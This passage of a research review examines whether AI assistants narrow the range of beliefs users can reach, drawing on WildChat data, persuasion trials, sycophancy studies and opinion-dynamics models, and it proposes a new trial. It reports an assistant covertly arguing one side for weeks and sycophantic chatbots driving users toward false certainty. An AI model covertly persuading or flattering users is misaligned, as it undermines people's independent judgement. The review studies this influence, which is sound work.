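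Studies of opinions give other reasons for caution about simulated populations. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs less than the models imitating them did. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), the opinions models generate for a social group often vary much less than those of its real members. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three messages from peers on a topic such as universal basic income, and the overall distribution of their views barely changed. Qiu and colleagues' simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence about whether real people would converge, or how fast.

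### What WildChat users wrote about

The real conversations come from WildChat, a public collection. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to OpenAI's models, from April 2023 to May 2024, to people who agreed to share their chats. Qiu and colleagues counted 837,989 conversations in the collection and removed 97,809 that looked like automated use.

A language model picked out the concepts in each message, such as "climate change", and a clustering program arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis kept the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues drew random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both:

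diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of the tree ÷ size of the shared branch]) ÷ log(size of the tree).

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts, the ratio would be 1,000 and the diversity would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The diversity would be 1 if all the concepts were unrelated and 0 if they were all identical.

Repetition has a large effect on this measure. If one concept made up 10% of mentions and all the concepts were unrelated, one pair of mentions in a hundred would be identical, and diversity would fall from 1 to 0.33. A single popular topic could therefore lower the figure even if everything else people wrote about stayed as varied as before.

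| Moral, political and religious concepts | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the whole period | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over the whole period | Rose |
| After the switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Trend turned downward |
| After the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Trend turned downward |
| After the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Trend turned downward |
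| Heavy users, for each version switch | Fell, but could be chance (p = 0.07) |

Qiu and colleagues describe "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" after new releases, but they test for a change in slope, meaning that diversity started to fall faster or rise more slowly from the day of the switch. They graph these changes and give numbers only for the most active 1% of users. On two secondary measures of topic variety, each switch coincided with a fall of about 0.1, apparently in standard deviations. The other four measures, including the main one, gave no statistically significant result.

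The rise in diversity in GPT-3.5 conversations matters because they made up about three quarters of the collection. However, other measures gave conflicting results on whether diversity in these conversations rose or fell. Diversity also tended to increase with use among less active users and decrease among the most active. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more things to do with the assistant, and that those who find it unhelpful leave.

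### Other explanations for the drops

WildChat's users were an unusual group, although Qiu and colleagues state that the dataset has no self-selection bias. Its conversations came from chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the free, anonymous service may have attracted technically skilled people, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people who wanted explicit material. Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most closely resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

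The mix of requests also changed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations between March 2023 and September 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. In the Copilot data, individuals hardly changed their habits, and most of the overall trends came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same happened in WildChat, the diversity of messages could have changed without any one user becoming narrower, just as the spread of opinion fell when Ana and Dev left town.

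Qiu and colleagues' test assumes that other influences change gradually, so a sharp turn on the day of a switch must come from the new version. Even if so, the new version could have affected messages without any feedback loop. Zhao and colleagues found that toxic replies from the chatbot dropped sharply after OpenAI's update of June 2023. More than 10% of users' messages were themselves toxic, mostly sexual, so some people probably changed their requests or left when the chatbot became stricter. The GPT-4 conversations may also reflect a change in who used the service, because Zhao and colleagues suspended it from July to October 2023 to save money.

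The analysis of heavy users avoids some of these problems by comparing each user with themselves, but it provides the weakest evidence for a drop.

The measure also doesn't record what people believe. If one user writes that abortion should be legal and another that it should be banned, both messages contain the concept "abortion". Measured diversity could therefore fall while a population splits into hostile camps over a single issue, or rise while people who agree about everything discuss more topics. Many of the messages don't express the writer's beliefs. Someone who asks for a story about a holy war may not support one, and Zhao and colleagues classed 62% of opening messages in a sample of English conversations as creative writing or help with it.

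### Writing that sounds alike

There is better evidence that people's writing is becoming more similar. A study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar but losing the identity* (2026) reports that variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier use of language models continued to reduce the complexity of language.

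The researchers also had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting reduced variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, but 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Programs that guess an author's personal characteristics from their writing became six percentage points less accurate.

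Convergence of style is weak evidence that beliefs are converging. Suppose Ana writes a letter against the tram, Dev writes one in favour, and both ask an assistant to improve the wording. The letters may end up with the same sentence lengths and the same polite opening while Ana and Dev disagree as much as ever. The high similarity scores don't establish that beliefs are converging either, at least if they come from sentence embeddings, because Wright and colleagues' pair of opposite claims about Claude Shannon scored 0.94.

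USC Dornsife, part of the university where Sourati studies, quotes him as saying that people's perspectives and reasoning strategies, as well as their style, become homogenised when the same models mediate them. An experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives some support for this in what people write. When participants relied heavily on AI to write an argumentative essay, the proportion of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in a control group. The paper interprets this as a failure to convey what the participants thought. If so, the opinions people express in writing can converge without any change in what they believe.

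Text could still affect beliefs later, because other people read it and companies train models on it. Training data made up of essays like these would represent the population as more neutral than it is. The autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues also suggests that slanted writing help can change the writer's own opinion.

### How widely users' opinions are spread

The most direct population evidence would come from comparing the spread of opinion among people who use assistants with the spread among people who don't. Surveys usually report averages instead. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that regular users scored almost 19 points higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to language models, but that difference doesn't show how much users disagree with one another, on AI or on anything else. Comparisons of the spread are hard to find, and they would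 be hard to interpret because people who choose to use an assistant may have differed from others before they started.

Experiments can avoid this problem by measuring the same people before and after a conversation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals, and a control group discussed travel. *DeliberationBench* compares the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups. Participants in the experiment and the polls rated the same 65 proposals.

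| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | After talking with AI | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | +0.10 to +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |

These models were not told to persuade people, so the experiment is closer to everyday use than most persuasion trials. It gives no sign that a ten-minute conversation makes people more alike. The small increase in spread could be due to chance (p = 0.07 for the difference from the control group).

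Whether people's beliefs become more or less extreme seems to depend on the task and the assistant. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who checked facts with an AI moved towards the ends of the belief scale, as expected if they became surer of the right answer. Hruschka and Appel (2026) programmed chatbots to argue against the views of US adults on polarised topics such as gun regulation, and the participants' views became less extreme.

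The Financial Times analysis found that chatbots nudged users towards moderate views, but it did not track what those users believed later. UnHerd (2026) also called the analysis's methods "at best, questionable".

### From a population to a person

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the spread changed by about 0.1 points, but individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points for US political issues and 1.30 for rules about chatbots. Some of the individual change is probably people answering slightly differently the second time. But many people can change their minds in different directions while the population looks almost the same. Individual and collective measures can also move in opposite directions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual writers more creative but made their stories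 less varied as a group.

Data that follow the same people over time give a lower bound on the range of beliefs each person can reach. If Ben goes from 40 to 52 after a month with an assistant, 52 was within his reach, but the data leave out any other beliefs he could have reached by asking different questions. If everyone in town ended up at 52, the data would show that each of them could reach 52, but not whether they could have ended up elsewhere.

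A population can also converge without being locked in. People are locked in when alternative views no longer appeal to them, which can be tested by seeing whether good evidence for a different view still changes their beliefs. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's trial, one conversation weakened conspiracy believers' firmly held beliefs by about a fifth.

Differences between people can also hide the range of beliefs each person could reach. Suppose two towns each have 100 residents who put the tram's chances at 40. In the first town, every resident could reach any belief from 30 to 55, depending on what they ask the assistant. In the second, half the residents could only move down, to as low as 30, and the other half could only move up, to as high as 55. After a month, half of each town is at 30 and half is at 55. A survey that followed every resident would give the same results in both towns.

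## Joining the parts into one model and testing its assumptions

A survey can't measure the range of beliefs each user could reach, so estimating that range requires a model with two parts. The first describes which answers a user can get, and the second describes how each answer changes what the user believes.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) set out a general form for such models in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. The user has an internal state, such as a belief. A state update rule gives the new state after each output from the system, and a measurement equation links the state to something researchers can observe, such as a click or a typed message. The system has its own state and its own two rules, and each side's output is the other's input. Dean, Dong and colleagues reviewed models of this form for recommender systems and found that researchers had mostly used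 them to anticipate harms and design remedies, and seldom to monitor real users.

### Twenty conversations

The model below joins the two parts in the simplest way. It is a new illustration rather than a published result, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Ben's belief about the tram runs from −1 (certain that it won't cut traffic) to 1 (certain that it will), and he starts at 0. He can get any answer between −0.8 and 0.8, because the assistant will argue either side but never claims certainty. Each conversation moves his belief a tenth of the way to the answer he gets. This is the gap-closing rule that roughly fitted the persuasion trials, with the share set to 0.1.

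If Ben always asks for the strongest case for the tram, each conversation shrinks the gap between his belief and 0.8 by a tenth. After 20 conversations, his belief is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 0.70. If he always asks for the strongest case against it, his belief ends up at −0.70. His reachable belief range is therefore −0.70 to 0.70, which corresponds to a 15% to 85% probability that the tram will cut traffic.

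Now suppose the assistant tailors its answers so that each one falls halfway between what Ben asked for and what he already thinks. Each conversation then closes only a twentieth of the gap, and after 20 conversations he can reach 0.51 in either direction, which makes his range 27% narrower. If as many residents ask for one side as for the other, the average belief in town stays at 0 with either assistant.

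The table compares tailoring with a different restriction, in which the assistant doesn't tailor but refuses to go beyond 0.58 on either side.

| Assistant | Furthest belief after 5 conversations | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers up to ±0.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Answers up to ±0.8, tailored halfway | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Answers up to ±0.58 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

After 20 conversations, the effects of tailoring and of a narrower answer range look identical. Given enough time, though, a user of the tailoring assistant gets almost to 0.8, while a user of the assistant with the narrower range never passes 0.58. In this model, tailoring slows changes in a user's beliefs, and a narrower answer range makes some beliefs unreachable.

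Tailoring also narrows the range of beliefs people can reach most on the side they disagree with. Someone who starts at −0.5 could reach 0.64 in 20 conversations without tailoring, but only 0.33 with it. In the other direction, the limit hardly changes, from −0.76 to −0.69.

The 27% figure is not an estimate for any real assistant. Tailoring would narrow the range by only 11% if each conversation closed a fifth of the gap instead of a tenth, and by 48% if it closed a hundredth. Nobody knows whether "halfway" is realistic, either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a test in which models agreed with a simple statement of a wrong opinion 64% of the time on average, and from 47% to 95% of the time depending on the model family. But this test measures how often models agree, not how far their answers shift.

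### Sycophantic answers that bring people together

The model makes the testable prediction that two users with opposing views who ask plain questions will move apart only if the assistant gives answers more extreme than their own views. Suppose the users start at −0.5 and 0.5, and the assistant's balanced answer is 0. One conversation without tailoring reduces the distance between them from 1 to 0.90. If the assistant tailors its answers halfway to each user's view, the distance falls to 0.95. If it tailors them completely, so that each user hears their own view back, the distance stays at 1.

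Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found roughly this pattern in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no chat. When the AI was instructed to be more sycophantic, people converged less, and the distance between them was not clearly different from that in the group without a chat.

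Most researchers would have guessed wrong. Of 249 whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

The match with the model is encouraging but loose. Participants made a decision after one chat, so the experiment measured neither lasting beliefs nor the range of decisions they could have reached by asking for the opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann also explain the result differently. They think users learn from the facts in a slanted answer and discount the slant they have come to expect. In their account, sycophancy affects convergence only when there is more or less of it than users expect, whereas in the gap-closing model any tailoring slows convergence.

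### What eight weeks of remarks should have done

Velez and colleagues had an assistant covertly argue about basic income for eight weeks. Their trial shows what happens if a model treats every exposure as equal.

People in the covert group had an average of 1.21 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If each had moved them as much as the open conversation did (0.36 SD), the total shift would have been about 0.44 SD. A more cautious estimate ignores repeats. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so this estimate is 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, though both are far too high.

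| How to count exposure | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| Every persuasive conversation, at full strength | 0.44 SD |
| Each person reached, once, at full strength | 0.18 SD |
| Every persuasive conversation, scaled by length | 0.11 SD |
| Each person reached, once, scaled by length | 0.05 SD |
| Observed | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) |

In the rows scaled by length, a covert remark counts as a quarter of a full conversation because it typically contained about a quarter as many words about basic income. Only the last prediction falls within the margin of error, and it was fitted after the fact. Words are a crude unit of persuasion, and other adjustments might work as well.

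Full conversations and passing remarks also differ in more than length. In a full conversation, the user raises objections and the assistant answers them over several turns. A remark about basic income at the end of a reply about household budgets gets no such exchange, and the user may skim past it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that shifts grew with the number of checkable claims, so it may be better to count arguments than conversations. For Ben, "twenty conversations" has to mean twenty in which he discusses the tram.

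### Eight assumptions

The combined model already drops two assumptions of Dean and Morgenstern's model: that the catalogue is fixed and that users recoil from items they dislike. It keeps or adds six others.

| Assumption | Verdict | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of items | False, but easy to replace | Sample answers to find the ends of the answer range |
| A short list of opinion dimensions | Workable for one claim at a time | Model each claim separately |
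| Exposure at every step | False in ordinary use | Count only conversations on the topic |
| A constant step size | False | Let it vary with the user, the direction and the amount of argument |
| Recoil from disagreement | Wrong for the average user | Let people move towards the answer |
| No forgetting | False | Add a pull back to the starting belief |
| One source of information | False, with an effect of unknown size | Add friends and other sources |
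| Honest survey answers | Largely untested | Model statements and beliefs separately |

An assistant has no catalogue, but the gap-closing rule doesn't require one. The furthest belief always comes from the most extreme answer, so only the two ends of the answer range matter. Cheng and colleagues' sampling method could estimate these ends, given a reliable way to score positions. Scoring mistakes at the ends also distort the result most. One misread answer that moved the upper end from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise Ben's apparent limit after 20 conversations from 0.70 to 0.79.

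A single measure of opinion can combine beliefs that a chatbot shifts by different amounts. In Velez and colleagues' preliminary test on social media, a chatbot favourable to social media reduced agreement that heavy use harms young people's mental health by 0.18 SD, and agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 SD. Support for banning under-16s fell by only 0.05 SD, which could be chance. The range of beliefs someone can reach could therefore be wider on a factual claim than on the policy that seems to follow from it.

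Exposure is much rarer than the models assume. The covert assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would need more than a year to hear about it 20 times. The low rate affects what is likely to happen to users more than what they could do, because Ben can bring up the tram whenever he wants.

The step size varies, which changes the shape of the range as well as its width. The open conversation about basic income moved supporters 0.42 SD against the policy but opponents only 0.22 SD towards it. If Ben's view of the tram followed a similar pattern, closing a tenth of the gap on the way down and a twentieth on the way up, it could move from 0 down to −0.70 but up to only 0.51. If anything, people with stronger views also moved less, by 0.08 SD for each point further from the middle of a five-point scale. The gap-closing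 rule doesn't predict this.

The evidence against recoil is the strongest of all, because people in the persuasion trials moved towards arguments they had opposed. Some people may still ignore arguments that are too far from their own view. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) studies a well-known rule of this type, in which an opinion influences only people within a set distance of it. If Ben's limit were 0.5, he would ignore the strongest case for the tram, at 0.8, however often he asked for it. But if he asked for a mild case first and for stronger ones as his belief moved, he would get to 0.69 in 20 conversations, almost as far as before. A halfway-tailoring assistant would give him a first answer at 0.4, close enough to influence him, even if he asked for the strongest case. Under this rule, tailoring can help a user who doesn't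 know to start with a milder case for an opposing view.

### Forgetting and other people

Once the model includes forgetting, tailoring puts some beliefs out of reach instead of only slowing movement toward them, because each conversation has to make up for the fading of earlier ones. In the social media test, the effect on attitudes halved roughly every four weeks. If Ben discusses the tram once a week and his belief drifts back toward 0 at that rate, it never gets past 0.33, however many years he continues. With halfway tailoring, it never gets past 0.20. Daily conversations would raise these limits to 0.66 and 0.55.

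In a related rule by Friedkin and Johnsen, each new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion and the opinions they see others express, so their starting point always influences them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* uses this rule and adds an AI that rewrites what people post. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2, and that the AI shifts each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The first posts appear at 0.53. People's opinions move towards these posts, so their next posts are slightly closer to 0.8, and the AI shifts those too. Opinions settle at about 0.59, nearly three times as far from 0.5 as the first posts were.

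Other people can also limit how far a user's view moves. If Ben talks with a friend after every conversation with the assistant, and the friend stays at 0 and also moves him a tenth of the way toward their own view, Ben's long-run limit falls from 0.80 to 0.42. A friend with a view more extreme than 0.8 would take him further than the assistant could alone.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, point out that existing models of chatbots and delusion include only the user and the chatbot. In their own model, users of a sycophantic chatbot also conform to their neighbours in a social network. Without help the network keeps a false belief, but a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can correct it. This result offers limited reassurance because the model assumes that the teachers ignore everyone else and grow more convinced at a steady rate without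 limit, which guarantees that they eventually succeed. No experiment has measured an assistant's influence against that of friends on the same question.

### What people say and what they believe

All the evidence on beliefs is self-reported. Participants in the persuasion trials may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, particularly when the aim was obvious. In the basic income trial, people rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on how much it was meant to persuade them. Wanting to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that are still detectable weeks later, but it could inflate the immediate effects, which most estimates of the step size are based on.

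*Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) models each person as having a private opinion and a public one. What others say can affect the two opinions by different amounts or even in opposite directions. The researchers ask how much an observer could learn from a perfect record of the public opinions alone.

Part of the difficulty is telling apart two numbers, one for how strongly a person's private opinion persists and one for how strongly their public opinion does. From the record, an observer can work out only the sum and product of the two. If the sum is 1.1 and the product is 0.24, the numbers must be 0.8 and 0.3, but the observer doesn't yet know which is which. The person's first public change usually shows this, provided that people keep some attachment to their original private opinion. Wu and colleagues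 construct an exception in which two pairs of people make identical public statements forever, although a person's private opinion moves towards what their partner says in one pair and away from it in the other.

Ben could likewise tell an assistant that it has a point while privately becoming more doubtful. Some evidence suggests that people's public and private opinions usually move together. *DEBATE* (2025) compared real discussion groups with groups of language models playing people, and found that disagreement in 20 human groups fell by 0.12 in public posts and by 0.11 in private opinions. But participants reported even their private opinions to researchers.

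### Different rules that fit the same record

Wu and colleagues study identifiability. A feature of a model is identifiable if changing it would change the data. Dean, Dong and colleagues note that when a feature isn't identifiable, collecting more data of the same type won't help. This problem matters more for measuring the range of beliefs users can reach than for making a forecast, because two rules can give the same results for what users did but different results for what would have happened if they had asked for something else.

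In the combined model, different causes can produce similar or identical records. If Ben becomes harder to move with practice, so that his step size falls from 1/10 to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, he can reach 0.55 in 20 conversations. That is close to the 0.51 he could reach with a constant step size and a tailoring assistant. With a noisy survey, we could easily mistake one for the other, although the first limit comes from Ben and the second from the product. The effect of the friend who stays at 0 is even harder to identify, because forgetting a tenth of any change between conversations would produce exactly the same record. But Ben's range would widen when he stopped seeing the friend only if the friend, rather than forgetting, had been limiting it.

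The eight-week result leaves the same ambiguity in real data. Two possible rules both give a remark a quarter of the effect of a full conversation. Under the first, the effect lasts but later remarks add nothing. Under the second, every remark adds to the total but half of its effect fades within two weeks.

| | Repeats add nothing | Repeats add up but fade |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shift in the eight-week trial | 0.05 SD | 0.04 to 0.05 SD |
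| Shift after a year of weekly remarks | 0.09 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Shift after a year of weekly full conversations | 0.36 SD | Up to 1.2 SD |

Both rules fit the trial, though the second prediction depends on how many of the remarks came late in the eight weeks. The second rule implies that people with more exposure should have moved further. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the expected difference between their most and least exposed thirds is only about 0.04 SD, which is too small for the trial to detect reliably. For someone who deliberately seeks out one side every week, the second rule allows a shift more than three times as large.

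An average can also hide large changes in what individual users believe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly from evidence but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user starts with even odds on a claim, and each message multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the direction it supports, so twelve messages in a row supporting the same side make the user more than 99% certain. With a chatbot that always agrees, the user voices an opinion, hears support for it, becomes surer and is likely to voice it again. Half the simulated users became almost certain of the truth and the other half almost certain of the opposite. The average belief stayed near 50% throughout, as it would have if nobody had changed their mind.

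This rule also reverses the effect of agreement on the range. In the gap-closing model, an assistant that leans towards the user's view makes other beliefs harder to reach. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot would support the opposite opinion just as strongly if the user deliberately voiced it, and 20 messages could take the user from even odds to near-certainty on either side. An impartial chatbot picks its facts without regard to what the user says, so the user couldn't steer it. The sycophantic chatbot's wide range has little value, because the user can reach false beliefs as easily as true ones.

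Simulations of whole populations also depend on the assumed rule. In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, people who trusted a shared AI converged. But *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023) reports 38.6% more diversity of opinion when everyone in a simulated network relied partly on language models than when nobody used them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models writing rather than beliefs, finds that personalised models lead authors to settle into separate styles instead of a shared one. In the combined model, by contrast, people who ask a tailoring assistant plain questions all drift to the same middle position, though more slowly.

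Even with complete data, the step size would be hard to estimate accurately. Borile and colleagues generated data from the bounded confidence rule and then tried to recover the step size. They knew everyone's starting opinion, who had met whom, which meetings had changed minds and the distance at which people stop listening, but their estimates were still 10–15% too high. An error of that size would matter little for Ben, whose limit after 20 conversations would rise from 0.70 to 0.73 at most. Estimating the step size and the listening distance together was harder. For some true values, a wide range of other combinations fitted the data almost equally well. Borile and colleagues expect more complicated models and less complete data to make such problems worse.

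Simulated users could fill the gaps because they can have the same conversation many times with different questions, but a step size taken from them would probably be too large, and so would any range calculated from it. In the 20 groups from *DEBATE*, private disagreement fell three times as much among the models playing people as among the people themselves. When the researchers removed each agent's initial opinion and first post from its memory, convergence roughly doubled.

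## What a direct measurement would have to do

Before they start measuring, researchers need a standard for which narrowing is harmful. Suppose Dev believes that the council has cancelled the tram. An assistant shows him the minutes of the meeting, in which the council voted to go ahead. He drops the belief, and no argument could now talk him back into it. The range of beliefs he can reach has shrunk, but he is better off. A measurement that counted every lost belief as harm would wrongly include this one.

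Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why it is hard to judge whether a change in someone's views is harmful. In their example, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them. No single policy is best for both versions of Bob. The same mathematics can describe an AI offering piano lessons that Bob dreads but would come to love, and in that case many of us would side with the later Bob. The size of a change in someone's views, or in the range of those views, therefore doesn't show whether the change was harmful.

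### Keeping the starting view

The simplest standard is that an assistant should leave users' views unchanged, much like Dean and Morgenstern's goal of stationary preferences. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, object that a model rewarded for this might prevent users from changing their minds even when they want to. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories before using the AI, the standard favours keeping him a believer. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI built to serve Bob's starting view would pull him back to it if his view later shifted.

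The standard also does not measure the range of beliefs a user can reach. A user whose belief stays at 40 for a year meets the standard whether or not they could have moved to 70 at any time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests a less rigid approach, in which an AI should take account of some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, depending on what caused them. A change that comes from considering all the relevant information should count for more than one that comes from chance or pressure. But researchers then need a way to find out what people would have preferred after careful consideration.

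### Matching what deliberation would produce

For a factual claim with a known answer, the evidence shows which way a belief should move. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as the standard for policy questions. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four US polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. For each proposal, they compared how far average opinion moved during the poll with how far it moved when other people discussed the topic with an AI model.

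The two sets of shifts tended to go in the same direction, both for US political issues (p = 0.02) and for rules about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who talked with a model about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have caused the pattern. The six models also influenced opinion in similar ways, although participants rated GPT-5 below the others on most measures of accuracy, persuasiveness and enjoyment. How much users like a conversation is therefore a poor guide to the direction in which it shifts their opinions.

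Matching the poll is reassuring about the average direction of influence, but an assistant could match it even if it severely narrows the range of beliefs users can reach. Suppose an assistant moved every user to the average opinion at the end of the poll and could move them nowhere else. It would match the poll's average shift on every proposal, but each user could reach only one belief about each.

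The polls are also an imperfect standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing material. Opinions and facts change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Kroner Dale and colleagues must assume that a different random sample of citizens would have moved in roughly the same way. They add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. An assistant might also give users information that the poll's participants never heard, and it would then score worse for being more informative. For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a mismatch as grounds for concern and warn developers against training models to match the polls.

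### Asking the user later

Researchers could instead let users judge the change themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which people, looking back from their final preferences, still support the path that led to them. The answer depends on when researchers ask, because someone might approve of a change after a week and regret it after a year.

A user who judges the assistant's influence may already have been changed by it. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), which discusses interventions on the brain, argues that letting the later self decide whether an intervention succeeded could make almost any intervention look successful. Giving the earlier self a veto, however, would rule out changes that people deliberately seek. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the converted Bob is glad that the AI converted him. Even scoring each exposure by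 how Bob feels at the time favours conversion, because the first scores −100 and every later one scores +100, so the total is positive by the third.

Immediate approval is a particularly poor guide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

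A user who approves of a change in their outlook may have lost the views that would have made them object to it. Regret is therefore better evidence than approval, because a user who regrets the change has kept enough of their earlier outlook to criticise it.

### Comparing with web search

Another possible standard is that users should be able to reach at least as wide a range of beliefs with an assistant as with a search engine. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide which beliefs are correct, and researchers can test it by giving some people a search engine and others an assistant.

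Carroll and colleagues considered a much stricter comparison, in which an AI is acceptable only if every version of the person would be at least as well off with it as without it. In Bob's case, only an AI that does nothing passes. They conclude that each of the eight standards they examined either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The search standard has its own flaw, because a search engine can produce a wide range of beliefs by showing people one-sided material. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people with opposite search terms about nuclear energy ended up with beliefs much further apart after using Google than after reading ChatGPT's answer. By this standard ChatGPT narrowed the range, but it may have done so by acknowledging both sides. Search pages also now give priority to AI-written overviews, as Wright and colleagues note, so a fair comparison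 would need a search engine with these switched off.

A reasonable compromise is to compare the range of beliefs users can reach with an assistant to the range they can reach with web search, and then look at which beliefs they have lost. It shouldn't count against the assistant when a user loses a belief that the evidence contradicts, as Dev did, but it should when users lose positions on an open question, especially if good evidence no longer moves them.

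### A two-stage trial

The following trial is a new proposal that nobody has run. It would test whether using an assistant for weeks changes how far people's beliefs can still shift.

1. Researchers ask people several times what they believe about a contested question, such as whether new tram lines cut traffic.
2. They randomly assign each person to one of four groups for eight weeks: no assistant, web search without AI answers, an ordinary assistant, or the same assistant with memory.
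3. Once a week, everyone spends 15 minutes looking into the question in their own way, using their group's tool. The group with no assistant can use anything except AI and search engines.
4. At the end, the researchers randomly assign half of each group to a strong case for the claim and the other half to a strong case against it. Everyone then rates the claim again.

The weekly task is necessary because people rarely raise any particular contested topic on their own. The drawback is that the trial would measure the effect of researching a question with an assistant, not of everyday use.

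In each group, the gap is the average belief after the case for the claim minus the average belief after the case against it. The table gives invented results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | After the case for | After the case against | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 44 | 52 | 16 |
| Web search | 61 | 43 | 52 | 18 |
| Ordinary assistant | 59 | 45 | 52 | 14 |
| Assistant with memory | 58 | 46 | 52 | 12 |

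A survey that compared only the averages would find no difference between the groups. The gaps would show that the beliefs of people who had used an assistant were harder to change.

Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial had no group without an assistant, so it could not make this comparison. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* comes closer, because it compared how far a persuasive model moved people who had and had not seen a warning. The proposed trial replaces the warning with weeks of using an assistant, and has the persuasive model argue both for and against a claim. If the model argued only for the claim, a group that had already drifted towards it would have less room to move and could look closed-minded.

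Every group should hear the final case from the same model, one that nobody used during the eight weeks, because people might respond differently to a familiar assistant than to a new one.

Even then, participants would not all hear the same arguments. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give the example of a therapist and an internet troll both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll escalates it, so they have very different experiences. Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, but not the effect of what was said in it. In the proposed trial, people with eight weeks of practice might question the chatbot more sharply and draw out different arguments. The researchers could give half of each group a fixed written case instead, to see whether the gaps still differ when everyone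 reads the same words.

A smaller gap might also mean that the assistant's users learned more about trams and now have better reasons for what they think. To check this, the researchers could add a question with a known answer and give some people a sound argument and others a misleading one. If the assistant's users resisted only the misleading argument, they would have become more discerning, but if they resisted both, they would have become harder to correct.

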